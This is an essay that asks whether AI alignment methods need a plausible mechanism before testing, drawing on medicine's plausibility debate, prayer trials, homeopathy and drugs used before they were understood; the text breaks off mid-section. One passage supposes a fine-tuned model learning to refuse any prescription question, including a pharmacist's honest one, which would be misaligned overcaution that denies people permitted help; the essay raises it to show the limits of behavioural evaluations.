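# Should AI safety methods need a plausible mechanism before they are tested? The medical plausibility rule applied to alignment research

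## The medical rule and what it would mean for AI

Biological plausibility is how well a claim about health fits what biologists and physicians already know about the body. The claim that a new painkiller works is plausible if its molecule resembles those of older painkillers that work, but it is implausible that a remedy still works after its makers have diluted away the active substance. Some physicians and ethicists argue for a rule that nobody should test an intervention on people in clinical trials if it has no biologically plausible way of working. Supporters of this plausibility rule aim it mostly at homeopathy, reiki (whose practitioners claim to channel a healing energy into patients) and trials in which strangers pray for the sick.

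Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety face a related choice. When they change how a model is trained and its behaviour improves, they often can't explain how the change worked. Should they have to offer a plausible mechanism, an account of the parts and steps through which a method produces its effect, before they test it? The medical rule can help answer this only as far as it is sound, which depends partly on who states it and on what grounds.

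### Who states the rule

The plainest version of the medical rule comes from two American physicians, David Gorski of Wayne State University and Steven Novella of Yale, who edit the blog Science-Based Medicine. In 2014 they published an editorial in *Trends in Molecular Medicine* in which they called trials of homeopathy and reiki unethical. According to Pulse's *Trials of complementary therapies ‘testing magic’*, they want doctors to run clinical trials only of treatments that are biologically plausible and have enough preclinical evidence (laboratory and animal results) to justify the money and the use of human subjects. The second condition is much less controversial than the first. A treatment that cured mice, for instance, could meet it even if nobody knew the treatment's mechanism.

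Novella's reasons are practical. In a statement carried by Medical Xpress (2014), he said that trials of highly implausible treatments are unlikely to show a benefit and that advocates are unlikely to drop a treatment after a negative result, so the research mainly lends "legitimacy to otherwise dubious practices". Gorski appeals to consistency. In Live Science's *Stop Testing 'Alternative' Treatments, Some Researchers Say*, he complains that some alternative treatments reached trials because they were popular, and he asks for one scientific standard for everything. His argument shows at most that reiki should not face a lower standard than a conventional drug, and it leaves open how high the standard should be for either.

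The rule also needs a definition of plausibility. In *Testing the implausible*, the physician Edzard Ernst (2026) calls a treatment plausible if its purported mechanism is compatible with established biochemical and physiological knowledge. This definition can be applied only after someone has proposed a mechanism, so it doesn't settle what to do about a treatment that has no known mechanism but doesn't contradict established knowledge. In *Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence* (2026), he complains that researchers in evidence-based medicine ask whether a treatment works in a study without first asking whether it could work at all.

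Critics of implausible treatments draw different conclusions. Gorski and Novella think trials of these treatments are unethical, which would give an ethics committee a reason to block them regardless of who pays. A post on the blog of The BMJ, a British medical journal, makes a narrower argument that research funds should not go to utterly implausible treatments because the money does more good elsewhere. A private donor could ignore that argument. In *Divine intervention?*, Jørgensen, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2009) accept that randomised trials, which assign patients to treatment or comparison by chance, can study prayer. They ask only that researchers interpret a positive result very carefully when the intervention has no credible mechanism.

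### What research ethics requires

If trials of implausible treatments are unethical, we would expect to find the reason among the general conditions for ethical research. Emanuel, Wendler and Grady set out seven such conditions in *What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?* (2000).

The first condition is social or scientific value. A study has value if it evaluates an intervention that could improve health, prepares the ground for such an intervention, or tests a hypothesis that can yield important knowledge of human biology. They justify this condition on the grounds that research resources are finite and that researchers should not expose people to possible harm without a possible benefit to society or science.

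The second condition is scientific validity. A study needs a clear objective, accepted methods, enough participants to answer the question and a design that researchers can carry out. A study that compares treatments must also test an open question. The ethicist Benjamin Freedman called this clinical equipoise, meaning that the expert community has not already agreed on whether the new treatment is better than the standard one or a placebo (a dummy treatment). The other five conditions are fair selection of subjects, a favourable balance of risks and benefits, independent review, informed consent, and respect for participants.

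None of the seven conditions mentions plausibility or mechanism. The passage on validity uses the word "plausible", but only to describe the plan for analysing the data. Emanuel and colleagues also hold that the seven conditions are enough for the vast majority of studies, which leaves little room for plausibility as an eighth. A defender of the rule therefore has to derive it from the existing conditions, which partly works. A trial of a treatment that cannot work seems to lack value, because the treatment cannot improve health. And if every expert thinks a homeopathic pill is equivalent to a placebo, there is no equipoise. But both arguments assume confidence that the treatment fails, and a missing mechanism alone does not justify that confidence. Not understanding how a treatment works may instead leave experts unsure whether it does.

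Under equipoise, an individual sceptic also doesn't decide whether a trial is acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* illustrates this with James Lind, a ship's surgeon who in 1747 tested six remedies on twelve sailors with scurvy, two sailors to each remedy. Lind felt strongly that sea water was a bad idea, but he gave it to one pair anyway. Experts did not agree on the question, so on the equipoise view his doubts did not make the trial improper.

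### The rule in codes and reference works

At least one popular account of prayer research lists biological plausibility among the criteria for whether clinical research is ethical and worth paying for, citing the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. The edition it cites does not include that criterion. The closest sentence describes usual practice and does not set a rule. According to that sentence, researchers "typically need to identify" several things before anyone can show that a treatment works, including what causes the illness, which dose is safe and effective, and the possible mechanisms by which a treatment might act. The current edition keeps the sentence nearly word for word.

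Researchers usually start testing a treatment in the laboratory, and often in animals. Phase 0 studies then try out interventions and methods for later use, and may look for a drug's mechanism of action. In phase 1, a small number of people take the drug so that researchers can find a dose and see how the drug and the body affect each other. Phase 2 enrols more people to learn more about the risks and look for any sign of benefit. Phase 3 rigorously tests whether the treatment works, with hundreds or thousands of patients and often with random assignment. Phase 4 studies follow the treatment in ordinary medical use. The whole process can take 10 to 15 years. Researchers investigate the mechanism as part of this process and may still be working on it when the formal phases begin, so the process is compatible with requiring a plausible mechanism but not a proven one.

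Ethical codes support the rule somewhat more, though only by inference. The World Medical Association adopted the *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), an international statement of ethical principles for medical research, in 1964 and last amended it in October 2024. An article in Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, argues that homeopathy trials may be unethical because an earlier version of the declaration says research must "conform to generally accepted scientific principles" and rest on a thorough knowledge of the literature. The article also cites a similar US National Institutes of Health requirement that trials be scientifically valid and have a clear objective.

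A requirement to conform to accepted scientific principles rules out trials of homeopathy only if it applies to the treatment. If it applies to the study, a careful randomised trial of homeopathy could pass. Emanuel and colleagues explain validity as the use of "accepted scientific principles and methods, including statistical techniques", which describes a study rather than a treatment. The outright rule against testing implausible treatments therefore comes from particular physicians and commentators, who read it into more general language.

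### Bradford Hill's caution

Epidemiology, the study of patterns of disease in populations, also uses plausibility. In *The Environment and Disease*, a lecture to the Royal Society of Medicine, the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill (1965) discussed how to decide whether an association, say between a dust and a lung disease, is causal. He offered nine viewpoints, among them the strength of the association, its consistency across inquiries, and whether the disease becomes more common as exposure rises. He considered plausibility, the sixth, helpful but a feature "we cannot demand", because what is biologically plausible depends on the biological knowledge of the day.

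Hill cited Percivall Pott's 18th-century observation that chimney sweeps suffered an excess of scrotal cancer, which nobody at the time had the biology to support or refute. He also cited a 19th-century prize essayist who thought it absurd that a passenger on an emigrant ship might catch typhus from the vermin on the sick, which is how typhus spreads. His most striking case was a nickel refinery in South Wales with about a thousand workers and pensioners. Between 1929 and 1938, sixteen of them died of lung cancer and eleven of cancer of the nasal sinuses. National rates predicted about one death from lung cancer and less than one from nasal sinus cancer. Nobody had identified the agent, and for a long time animal experiments gave no clue, but Hill accepted the figures as proof of a grave industrial hazard.

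This is a strong objection to any strict demand for mechanism, but it does not quite address the plausibility rule. Hill was interpreting data he already had, while the rule concerns whether to collect data in the first place, at some cost and some risk to patients. His seventh viewpoint, coherence, is also closer to what Gorski and Novella have in mind. It holds that a causal interpretation should not seriously conflict with the generally known facts about the disease. Hill accepted gaps in knowledge more readily than contradictions, but he insisted that none of his nine viewpoints, including coherence, was indispensable. *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* (2004) notes the irony that his lecture became famous as a checklist, though he never claimed to be writing one.

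A later commentary, *Epidemiology and biological plausibility in assessing causality* (2021), argues that plausibility matters for deciding whether one thing causes another. But it comes from outside the epidemiological study and is a poor guide to whether that study is valid. A result that is hard to explain does not mean the study was badly run.

### Alignment methods and how researchers test them

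The AI models behind chatbots are very large mathematical functions that take in text and return a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine those probabilities. A program, rather than a person, sets them during training. It feeds text through the model, measures the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. Let θ be all the weights, and let the loss L(θ) be the average of −log p, where p is the probability of the correct fragment. In the simplest version, each training step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where the gradient ∇L(θ) gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η is a small step size.

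A model with this training can continue almost any text, including text its developers don't want it to produce. An alignment method is a change that developers make to a model's data, training, instructions or internals to get the behaviour they want. They may filter the training data, write standing instructions that precede every conversation, or alter the numbers that pass through the network while it runs. Very often they use fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. To stop a chatbot from helping people forge prescriptions, for example, they might write a few thousand requests, pair each with the answer they want, and train the model further on these pairs. In another common approach, reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, people or a program score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

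To see whether the method worked, the developers run a behavioural evaluation, which looks only at what the model does. Suppose they give the model 500 new requests for forged prescriptions, and it helps with 200 before fine-tuning and 10 afterwards. If a second copy, fine-tuned for the same amount on unrelated text, still helps with 195, then the chosen examples made the difference. This is evidence of effect, and it serves much the same purpose as the result of a randomised trial.

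The count does not show what the model learned. It may have learned to refuse requests for forgeries, or to refuse anything that mentions prescriptions, including a pharmacist's honest question. It could also be responding to a style of wording that the test requests share with the training examples but that real forgers would not use. The score is 10 out of 500 in every case, but the consequences outside the test are very different.

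Researchers often cannot tell these cases apart by looking inside the model. They can print every weight before and after fine-tuning, and they know the arithmetic of every step, but they usually lack a description of the computation that the new weights carry out. This description is hard to get from the weights because fine-tuning may change billions of them by tiny amounts, usually no single number represents "forgery", and very different sets of weights can give identical answers to any finite list of questions. Researchers in interpretability, the study of that internal computation, have found such descriptions for some behaviours but not for most. A physician is in a similar position if she knows the exact molecule in a pill and knows that patients recover, but does not know what the molecule does in the cell.

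If developers adopted the plausibility rule literally, they could not run the prescription experiment until somebody had described a way for it to work that fits established knowledge. This would be easy for a method as familiar as fine-tuning on examples, but it might not be for an odd proposal. The analogy with medicine is weaker here because Ernst can judge a treatment against biochemistry and physiology, which are old and detailed sciences. Knowledge of how trained networks compute is new and incomplete, so researchers can seldom use it to support or rule out a proposed mechanism.

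### Before a test and before reliance

Anyone who proposes a mechanism requirement, a demand for evidence of how a method works, must also decide when it applies. It could apply before testing, when a researcher asks for computer time to try a method on an experimental copy of a model. It could also apply before a company relies on the method by releasing a model to the public and citing the method as a reason to think the model safe. Before the test, researchers have little to go on except argument, analogy and perhaps some results from smaller models. By the time of release, they have test results and an altered model to examine. Wrongly refusing a test loses a method that might have worked, while misplaced reliance exposes the public to a badly behaved model.

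Gorski and Novella's rule concerns what to require before a test. The advice of Jørgensen and colleagues on positive results, like most of what Hill said, concerns what to require before relying on a finding. Hill was discussing when to act on an association, and he did not think one must always wait for the full causal chain; sometimes "a few links may suffice". A person can consistently let researchers test whatever they like and still refuse to release a model on the basis of a score that nobody can explain. It is also consistent to require a plausible mechanism before a method is tried, and then to judge the method only by the trial's result.

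## The prayer trials and the case against running them

Researchers have run many trials of prayer that the plausibility rule would have prevented. They studied intercessory prayer, in which one person asks God to help another. Patients who know about the prayers may feel cared for, which could help them by ordinary psychological means. Most researchers therefore recruited strangers to pray from a distance, and kept patients and doctors from knowing who was in the prayer group. Cadge (2012) observes in *Possibilities and Limits of Medical Science*, a history of the debate, that scientists would start to run out of explanations if the patients in that group still did better.

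### The main trials

A San Francisco cardiologist ran the first prayer trial to cause much argument. In *Positive therapeutic effects of intercessory prayer in a coronary care unit population*, Byrd (1988) describes randomly assigning 393 heart patients, 192 to a prayer group and 201 to a control group. Three to seven born-again Christians prayed daily for each patient in the prayer group, asking for a rapid recovery without complications or death. Byrd then graded each patient's hospital stay as good, intermediate or bad. It was bad for 14% of the prayer group and 22% of the controls, a gap that chance alone would produce less than once in a hundred trials. In his acknowledgements, he thanked God for responding to the prayers.

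The physician Gary Posner examined the details in *God in the CCU?* (1990). Byrd had also compared the groups on 26 kinds of complication and treatment. Six of these favoured the prayer group at the usual threshold of P < 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in twenty. If a treatment is useless, 26 independent comparisons will still yield 26 × 0.05 = 1.3 such results on average, and at least one of them 74% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁶). Six is well above that, but the results were not independent. Heart failure is treated with diuretics and pneumonia with antibiotics, so a chance excess of heart failure among the controls could account for much of the list. Byrd conceded that the six results could not count individually and relied partly on his overall grade, but the linked complications affected that grade too. The groups did not differ in deaths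 or length of stay, although the intercessors had prayed about both. A developer who compares a model on 26 benchmarks before and after fine-tuning can make the same mistake.

The blinding may also have been imperfect. In an essay on the blog Science-Based Medicine, an anaesthetist notes that the intercessors received updates on their patients' condition. Somebody with access to the unit must therefore have known who was in which group.

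In *A randomized, controlled trial of the effects of remote, intercessory prayer*, Harris, Gowda and colleagues (1999) tried to replicate Byrd's result with 990 patients in a Kansas City coronary care unit. They did not tell the patients about the trial, which drew complaints about consent, and only the chaplaincy's secretary knew the assignments. The prayer group did about 10% better on a summary score that the researchers had devised, but prayer made no difference to the length of stay. Sloan and Bagiella pointed out in *Data Without a Prayer* (2000) that it made no difference on Byrd's scale either, and that nobody had validated the new score. The trial therefore gives little support to Byrd's result.

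The next trial, MANTRA II, was more ambitious. Researchers led from Duke University enrolled 748 patients who were due for a procedure on the arteries of the heart, at nine sites between 1999 and 2002, according to Duke Health (2005). Sasser describes the design in *Spirituality as Therapy*. The researchers assigned each patient to prayer or no prayer, and separately to a bedside session of music, imagery and touch or to no session. Christian, Jewish, Muslim and Buddhist congregations received the patient's name, age and condition and prayed in their usual way. In the final year the researchers recruited more congregations to pray for the people who were praying. Neither prayer nor the bedside session made a difference to major heart problems in hospital, or to deaths or readmissions over six months.

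The largest of these trials was the *Study of the Therapeutic Effects of Intercessory Prayer (STEP)* (Benson, Dusek and colleagues, 2006), which enrolled 1,802 patients due for coronary bypass surgery at six US hospitals. The researchers told two groups of patients that strangers might or might not pray for them. Strangers prayed for one of these groups (604 patients) but not the other (597). The researchers truthfully told the remaining 601 patients that strangers would pray for them. Two Catholic groups and one Protestant group received a daily fax with patients' first names and last initials. They prayed for each patient for 14 days, starting the night before surgery, and added a set phrase asking for a quick recovery with no complications.

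Among patients who did not know whether strangers were praying for them, 52% of those prayed for had a complication within 30 days, compared with 51% of those not prayed for. The relative risk was 1.02, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.15. Even at the favourable end of that interval, prayer would have reduced the complication rate by only about four percentage points, less than the ten-point fall the researchers had designed the trial to detect.

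Complications occurred in 59% of the patients who knew that strangers were praying for them. This is a problem for anyone who relies heavily on plausibility, because knowing about the prayers was the only part of the treatment that could have worked through ordinary psychology. The researchers had hoped it would cut complications further, to 30%, but this group did worst. The result may not be real, since its P value of 0.025 equalled the threshold the researchers had set for their two main comparisons. Much of the excess came from atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, which developed in 32% of the informed patients and 24% of those who received prayer without knowing it. Benson and colleagues had no clear explanation and wrote that the excess "may be a chance finding". They were equally cautious about a secondary result among the patients who didn't know whether they were receiving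 prayer, in which 18% of the prayer group had a major event such as a heart attack or death, against 13% of the group without prayer.

### The Columbia fertility study

The most striking result came from a 2001 trial of in vitro fertilisation by Kwang Cha, Daniel Wirth and Rogerio Lobo. They reported that 50% of the women in the prayer group became pregnant, against 26% of the controls. The women were patients at a Korean hospital, and the people praying for them were in the United States, Canada and Australia.

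Problems with its authorship and conduct discredited the paper. Columbia University announced that the senior author had led the trial, but Jørgensen and colleagues recount that he first heard of it six to twelve months after it ended. He later withdrew his name. Wirth, who had organised the trial, went to prison for fraud. Critics also questioned the consent procedures and suspected that the data were fabricated, and Cadge reports that the editor eventually removed the article from the journal's website. There is little reason to believe the pregnancy figures, though none of this proves them false.

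The plausibility rule would have stopped this trial, but so would ordinary checks on who was running it. Considering plausibility was more useful after the trial. A drug that doubled pregnancy rates would be surprising, but a report that prayer from another continent had doubled them was surprising enough to make people look for fraud.

### Prayer for patients whose illness was over

In December 2001 the BMJ published *Effects of remote, retroactive intercessory prayer on outcomes*, a trial by Leonard Leibovici, a physician in Israel. Leibovici (2001) took the records of all 3,393 adults whose bloodstream infections one hospital had detected between 1990 and 1996. In July 2000 he divided the patients at random into two groups. Someone received a list of the first names in one group and said a short prayer for the recovery of the group as a whole. The patients had gone home or died four to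 ten years earlier.

Patients in the prayer group had spent less time in hospital (P = 0.01) and had shorter fevers (P = 0.04). Slightly fewer of them had died, 28.1% against 30.2%, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. Leibovici argued that nobody can assume God is subject to linear time, and concluded that doctors should consider using the treatment in clinical practice.

Unless prayer can change the past, chance produced all of these differences, because the patients' outcomes had already occurred when they were randomly assigned to two groups. If Leibovici had compared the groups on three unrelated outcomes, there would have been a 14% chance that at least one difference came out below P = 0.05, even without misconduct or error.

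The paper appeared in the journal's Christmas issue, which is known for odd and humorous research, and drew nearly a hundred online responses. Some readers saw the point and congratulated him on "Providence Based Medicine". Others criticised the statistics as they would those of any drug trial, noting for example that deaths did not differ between the groups. Two years later the physician Larry Dossey and a colleague used quantum theory to argue that the effect could be real. A physicist and a doctor replied that Dossey and his colleague had misunderstood the theory.

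In an April 2002 letter quoted by Cadge, Leibovici explained that he had wanted to ask whether readers would believe a study that looks sound but tests something entirely outside their model of the physical world. Readers could believe it, but that leads to paradoxes. They could look for flaws in the method, but the next study might have none. Or they could refuse from the start to apply trials to such questions, which was the option he chose. If the probability before the trial is "infinitesimally low", he wrote, the result will hardly change it, and nobody should run the trial.

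The arithmetic supports Leibovici. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that retroactive prayer works, and a positive result is 16 times as likely if it works as if it doesn't (80% against 5%). After a positive result, the chance is still only about 16 in a million. But Leibovici went on to say that nobody should test prayer in controlled trials, and his example does not establish that, because it involves a prayer that would have to alter the past. He would need a separate argument to show that prayer for a patient who is still ill is impossible in the same sense, rather than merely unexplained.

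### The Cochrane review

Cochrane is an international organisation that reviews medical trials, and doctors widely treat its reviews as the best summary of the evidence. Its review *Intercessory prayer for the alleviation of ill health* (Roberts, Ahmed and Hall, 2007) pooled ten trials with 7,646 patients, including the Columbia study and Leibovici's. It found slightly fewer deaths with prayer (relative risk 0.88, confidence interval 0.80 to 0.97). Jørgensen and colleagues discovered that Leibovici's retroactive study carried 75% of the weight in that estimate. The review did not mention that Leibovici had randomised the patients years after their outcomes.

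This happened partly because the reviewers used a fixed-effect analysis, which assumes that all the trials measure one common effect and so lets the largest trial dominate the result. In the 2009 version, Roberts, Ahmed, Hall and Davison analysed deaths with a random-effects model, which allows the effect to differ between trials. The relative risk became 0.77, but the confidence interval now ran from 0.51 to 1.16, so the data were compatible with no effect.

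The reviewers dropped the Columbia study from the new version, according to the essay on Science-Based Medicine, but kept Leibovici's. In their reply to critics, they called it "a rather serious paper, intended as a challenge". They also argued that it met the criteria they had fixed in advance, and that changing the criteria to exclude it would be unscientific. Peter Gøtzsche, one of the critics, ridicules this as cook-book science in *Praying for others to cure diseases?* (2026). The reviewers were partly right, since fixed criteria stop people from throwing out results they dislike. But criteria can also require the treatment to come before the outcome, which would have excluded Leibovici's study without any theory of how prayer works.

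The reviewers also changed their overall verdict. In 2007 they found the evidence interesting enough to justify further study of what they called the human aspects of prayer. In 2009 they wrote that they were "not convinced that further trials of this intervention should be undertaken" and would rather see the resources go to other questions in health care.

Opponents of prayer trials like to quote this verdict, but it gives the plausibility rule little support. The reviewers reached it only after ten trials, and they argued that the resources could be better used, not that a mechanism was lacking. It is also unclear whether the trials changed their minds, since the 2007 version already included STEP and both versions report ten trials and the same number of patients. The essay on Science-Based Medicine credits the critics' letters with the change and notes that the reviewers did not give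 their reasons for it.

### Objections to running the trials

Critics of these trials have made several independent complaints. The one closest to the plausibility rule is about mechanism. In *Prayer as a medical therapy* (2017), Ernst asks whether prayer by others can relieve symptoms and answers, "Why should it? It's utterly implausible!" Jørgensen and colleagues say that a god would have to exist, the prayer would have to reach that god or work in some other way unknown to science, and the god would have to be willing and able to change the course of an illness. They think each assumption is unlikely, so they would attribute any positive result to chance, bias or fraud. This is a good reason to distrust Byrd's result but a weaker reason not to run a trial, because a negative result would be believable, and the only complaint would be that sensible people had expected it.

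The complaint about money does not depend on mechanism. STEP took ten years and cost $2.4 million, according to Relias Media's *Study says: Prayer doesn't benefit heart patients*. Jonathan Jarry of McGill University argues in *Can Science Even Test Prayers?* that limited funds would be better spent on other research, and that believers won't stop praying because of a review. The same complaint could apply to a tenth trial of a well-understood drug that had failed in nine. The John Templeton Foundation, which critics accuse of using science to validate religion, funded STEP and might not have spent the money on heart drugs instead. Still, the trial took up the time of nurses, auditors and patients at six hospitals.

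Other critics say that nobody can control the treatment. Researchers can't stop relatives from praying, and about 96% of the patients in STEP expected friends, family or fellow worshippers to pray for them. Nobody knows the right dose, words or faith either. These problems make an effect harder to detect, but a trial can still test whether extra prayer from strangers helps. Harris and colleagues acknowledged this by calling their treatment supplementary prayer.

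On a more radical version of this view, no outcome could count against prayer, because God may hear it and answer in some other way. The Cochrane reviewers suggested that death might be a positive outcome, since a caring God may not wish to prolong suffering. If that is right, the trials were pointless whatever anyone thinks about mechanisms. *Prayer, randomized controlled trials and healing* (Andrade and Radhakrishnan, 2010) also argues that current scientific methods cannot test prayer's power to heal. But a critic who says prayer is untestable cannot also cite STEP as evidence that it fails.

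Some religious critics object to the trials because the Bible forbids putting God to the test. Sloan and Bagiella, who had criticised the statistics in the Kansas City trial, also thought that using science to validate religious rituals trivialises religion. A hospital chaplain in Cleveland wrote that such studies do a disservice to both science and religion. These objections give believers a reason not to take part, but an ethics committee at a secular hospital could hardly reject a trial on religious grounds, and doing so would not require any view about biology.

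### The case for testing prayer anyway

Edward Halperin set out arguments on both sides in *Should academic medical centers conduct clinical trials of the efficacy of intercessory prayer?* (2001) and left readers to weigh them. The oldest argument in favour of such trials is that people who say prayer heals are making a claim about recovery, which researchers can measure. C. R. B. Joyce and R. M. C. Welldon made this argument in 1965, when they reported a trial of 48 patients in London that found no difference. They wrote that exempting prayer from testing because it was not a conventional treatment meant replacing objectivity with "medical trade unionism".

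Harris and colleagues added that a trial can detect an effect before anybody can explain it. They cited Lind, whose sailors recovered from scurvy on citrus fruit long before anyone knew about vitamin C. Leibovici used the same comparison for retroactive prayer, so the comparison proves little by itself. It is a reply to people who object that the mechanism is unknown, but not to people who think they know there isn't one.

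Supporters also point out that patients already pray. Cadge cites surveys in which nearly 80% of Americans said they pray for their own health at least sometimes, and the 2007 Cochrane reviewers gave prayer's wide use as a reason to measure it. The argument would be stronger if the trials had tested the kind of prayer patients use. The intercessors in STEP normally know a patient's age and progress, talk with the family and choose their own words, but for the trial they received a first name and an initial by fax. Benson and colleagues therefore wrote that their results do not challenge the belief that private or family prayer helps.

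The best argument for the later trials is that the earlier ones had come out positive. By 1999 doctors could read in two mainstream medical journals that prayer by strangers helps heart patients. A ban on further trials would have left only arguments about plausibility to set against those papers. Instead, researchers ran larger and better trials, and most of these found no benefit. Besides MANTRA II and STEP, a trial with 799 patients discharged from a coronary care unit found no significant benefit (Andrade and Radhakrishnan, *Prayer and healing*). Cadge counts twelve articles on such studies between 2000 and 2006, of which fewer than a third were positive.

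The MANTRA II researchers responded to their null result by discussing the dose and timing of prayer, and a group of critics complained in Skeptic that supporters can always rescue the hypothesis with a new excuse. This bears out Novella's prediction that advocates will not drop a treatment after a failed trial. The trials could still be useful to everyone else, because a doctor who had read Byrd with an open mind had good reason to change her view after STEP.

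Even a committed sceptic could learn from the positive results. One physician, writing to the journal about the Kansas City trial, asked whether it was a reason to reassess statistical methods instead of the fundamental theories of science. If prayer by strangers does nothing, every positive trial is a false positive, and the share of positive trials roughly measures how often researchers using these methods would find benefits in an ineffective drug.

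## An unknown mechanism is different from an impossible one

Harris and colleagues defended their prayer trial by pointing out that citrus fruit cured scurvy long before anyone could explain why. In 2010 a committee of British MPs made a similar point when it reviewed whether the government's policy on homeopathy fitted the evidence. The committee declined to count homeopathy's implausibility against it, because some treatments have worked before anyone knew how. It still concluded, according to UK Parliament's *MPs urge Government to withdraw NHS funding of homeopathy* (2010), that the National Health Service should stop paying for homeopathy and that the medicines regulator should stop licensing the products.

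Turner (2017) argues in *Evaluating the UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee’s position* that the MPs misunderstood the case against homeopathy and so left out some of their best evidence.

### The implausibility argument

Homeopaths start with a substance that causes the patient's symptoms in healthy people, then repeatedly dilute and shake it. They believe that more dilution makes the remedy stronger. A remedy labelled 30C has been diluted thirty times, each time to one part in a hundred, for a total factor of 10⁶⁰. If a homeopath starts with about 6 × 10²³ molecules, the expected number remaining is 0.6 after twelve dilutions and 6 × 10⁻³⁷ after thirty.

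Turner reconstructs the critics' argument in three steps:

1. It is very implausible that there could be a mechanism by which the diluted ingredient works.
2. If it is very implausible that there could be a mechanism by which some component of a treatment works, then it is very unlikely that the component works.
3. So it is very unlikely that the diluted ingredient works.

The argument is only about the ingredient. Patients may still feel better because they expect to, and the MPs themselves thought homeopathy worked as a placebo.

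Critics have long made the first claim. John Forbes wrote of homeopathy's "glaring improbability" in the 19th century, and Turner cites a study finding that nine out of ten review articles on homeopathy in conventional medical journals open by questioning its plausibility. Turner had more trouble finding anyone who states the second claim, but it is easy to defend. Let W mean that the ingredient works, and let M mean that there is some mechanism by which it could work, whether or not anyone has thought of it. W cannot be true unless M is, so P(W) ≤ P(M). If the chance that any such mechanism exists is one in a million, the chance that the ingredient works is at most one in a million.

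The argument therefore depends on the words "could be" in the first premise. Let K mean that somebody has described a mechanism. W can be true when K is false. For example, citrus fruit cured scurvy before anybody had described the mechanism. A low P(K) therefore puts no limit on P(W).

Some critics say that homeopathy *cannot* work. Turner points out that the argument stays valid if "impossible" replaces "very implausible" throughout, but the first premise is then much harder to establish. Showing that homeopathy is very implausible does not show that it is impossible. He found the strongest statements mostly in editorials and commentaries, where the writers may have been exaggerating to close the debate.

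### Why the MPs' reply misses

The MPs accepted the first premise. They found it scientifically implausible that water could keep an imprint of a substance that is no longer there. Even if it could, they knew of no explanation for why a sugar pill would keep it too. They also quoted the pharmacologist David Colquhoun, who had told them that if homeopathy worked, all of chemistry and physics would have to be overturned.

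Then they set all this aside and judged homeopathy on randomised trials alone. They wrote that a lack of plausibility "does not necessarily mean that a treatment does not work".

Turner agrees, but thinks this answers a different argument. It would be a good reply to someone who said homeopathy doesn't work because nobody knows how it would. That person only lacks evidence of a mechanism, whereas the critics think they have evidence that there is none, because what chemists know about dilution rules one out. They are like someone who has looked in the garage and seen no car, rather than someone who hasn't looked. To answer the critics, the MPs would have had to reject one of the two premises, and they rejected neither.

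They were also somewhat inconsistent. They questioned whether anyone should fund research into how homeopathy might work, because the theories were so implausible. If implausibility is a good enough reason to withhold research money, it seems it should also count as at least some evidence about the treatment.

### When the absence of a mechanism is good evidence

Supporters of evidence-based medicine usually give little weight to reasoning about mechanisms, with good reason, since it once persuaded doctors to prescribe antiarrhythmic drugs that killed heart patients. The philosopher Jeremy Howick argues in *Exposing the Vanities-and a Qualified Defense-of Mechanistic Reasoning* that doctors don't need mechanistic reasoning to establish that a treatment works if they have high-quality controlled studies, but that it can count as evidence when they can overcome its usual problems.

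Howick sets two conditions, which also appear in *Evidence-based mechanistic reasoning* (2010). First, our knowledge of the chain from the treatment to an outcome that matters to patients must have no obvious gaps. Second, the reasoning must take into account that mechanisms in the body are complex and probabilistic. A drug may work as expected at one step and still fail to help because the body compensates at the next.

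Howick wrote these conditions mainly for people who infer a benefit from a known mechanism, and Turner adapts them for critics who infer that there is no benefit because there is no mechanism. His version of the first condition requires critics to know why no mechanism could exist, rather than just fail to think of one. His version of the second requires them to consider whether some complication in the case could make it an exception to what they know in general.

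Leibovici's prayer for patients whose illness had ended years earlier easily meets the first condition. Any mechanism, including one that nobody has imagined, would have to let a cause come after its effect. Howick himself thought the reasoning against Leibovici's hypothesis was of high quality. As for the second condition, a believer might reply that God is exempt from the ordinary order of cause and effect. Homeopaths argue similarly when they appeal to the large-scale structure or quantum properties of water. Nearly everything in medicine is complicated, so they need a reason to think that water's complexity would preserve a medical effect after the substance has gone.

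Turner concludes that if the MPs were right about the chemistry, they had strong evidence against homeopathy and should have used it, but he does not say that they were right. He also notes that homeopaths may have the easier task, because they only have to prevent their critics from ruling a mechanism out. Anyone who wants to block a trial on the grounds that the treatment is impossible likewise has to rule out a mechanism.

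### Treatments that doctors used before they understood them

The MPs were right about the history. In October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient at Massachusetts General Hospital while a surgeon removed a tumour from the patient's neck, and within months surgeons in Europe were using it too. Researchers have since identified proteins in nerve cells that general anaesthetics act on, but they still disagree about how acting on them causes unconsciousness.

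Bayer began to sell aspirin in 1899. It took until 1971 for the pharmacologist John Vane to show that the drug stops the body from making prostaglandins, which contribute to pain and inflammation.

The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that lithium had calmed ten patients with mania. Doctors still prescribe it for bipolar disorder, though nobody has fully explained why it works. Cade thought that some substance circulating in the body was poisoning his patients. He was wrong, but the theory led him to lithium more or less by accident. A committee that required a plausible mechanism might have let him go ahead because of this mistaken theory.

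These cases are good evidence against requiring a known mechanism, but they don't support homeopathy, because none of these drugs conflicted with anything well established. In 1846 people had known for centuries that alcohol and opium dull the senses, and no principle of chemistry implied that a vapour couldn't do the same. Aspirin was a modified version of a compound that doctors already used for pain and fever. The list also includes only successes, so it can't show how often unexplained treatments work.

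Ether also had the advantage of an obvious effect. A patient lying still while a surgeon cut his neck was strong evidence that it worked, and nobody needed a theory to interpret that. Lithium's effect took longer to establish because mania comes and goes by itself.

### From unexplained drugs to unexplained AI

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used aspirin and lithium to argue that doctors shouldn't insist on explainable medical AI. Many of the systems he had in mind are neural networks that make a diagnosis or a prediction. One might diagnose eye disease from a photograph of a retina, even though nobody, including its designers, can explain how it reached the answer.

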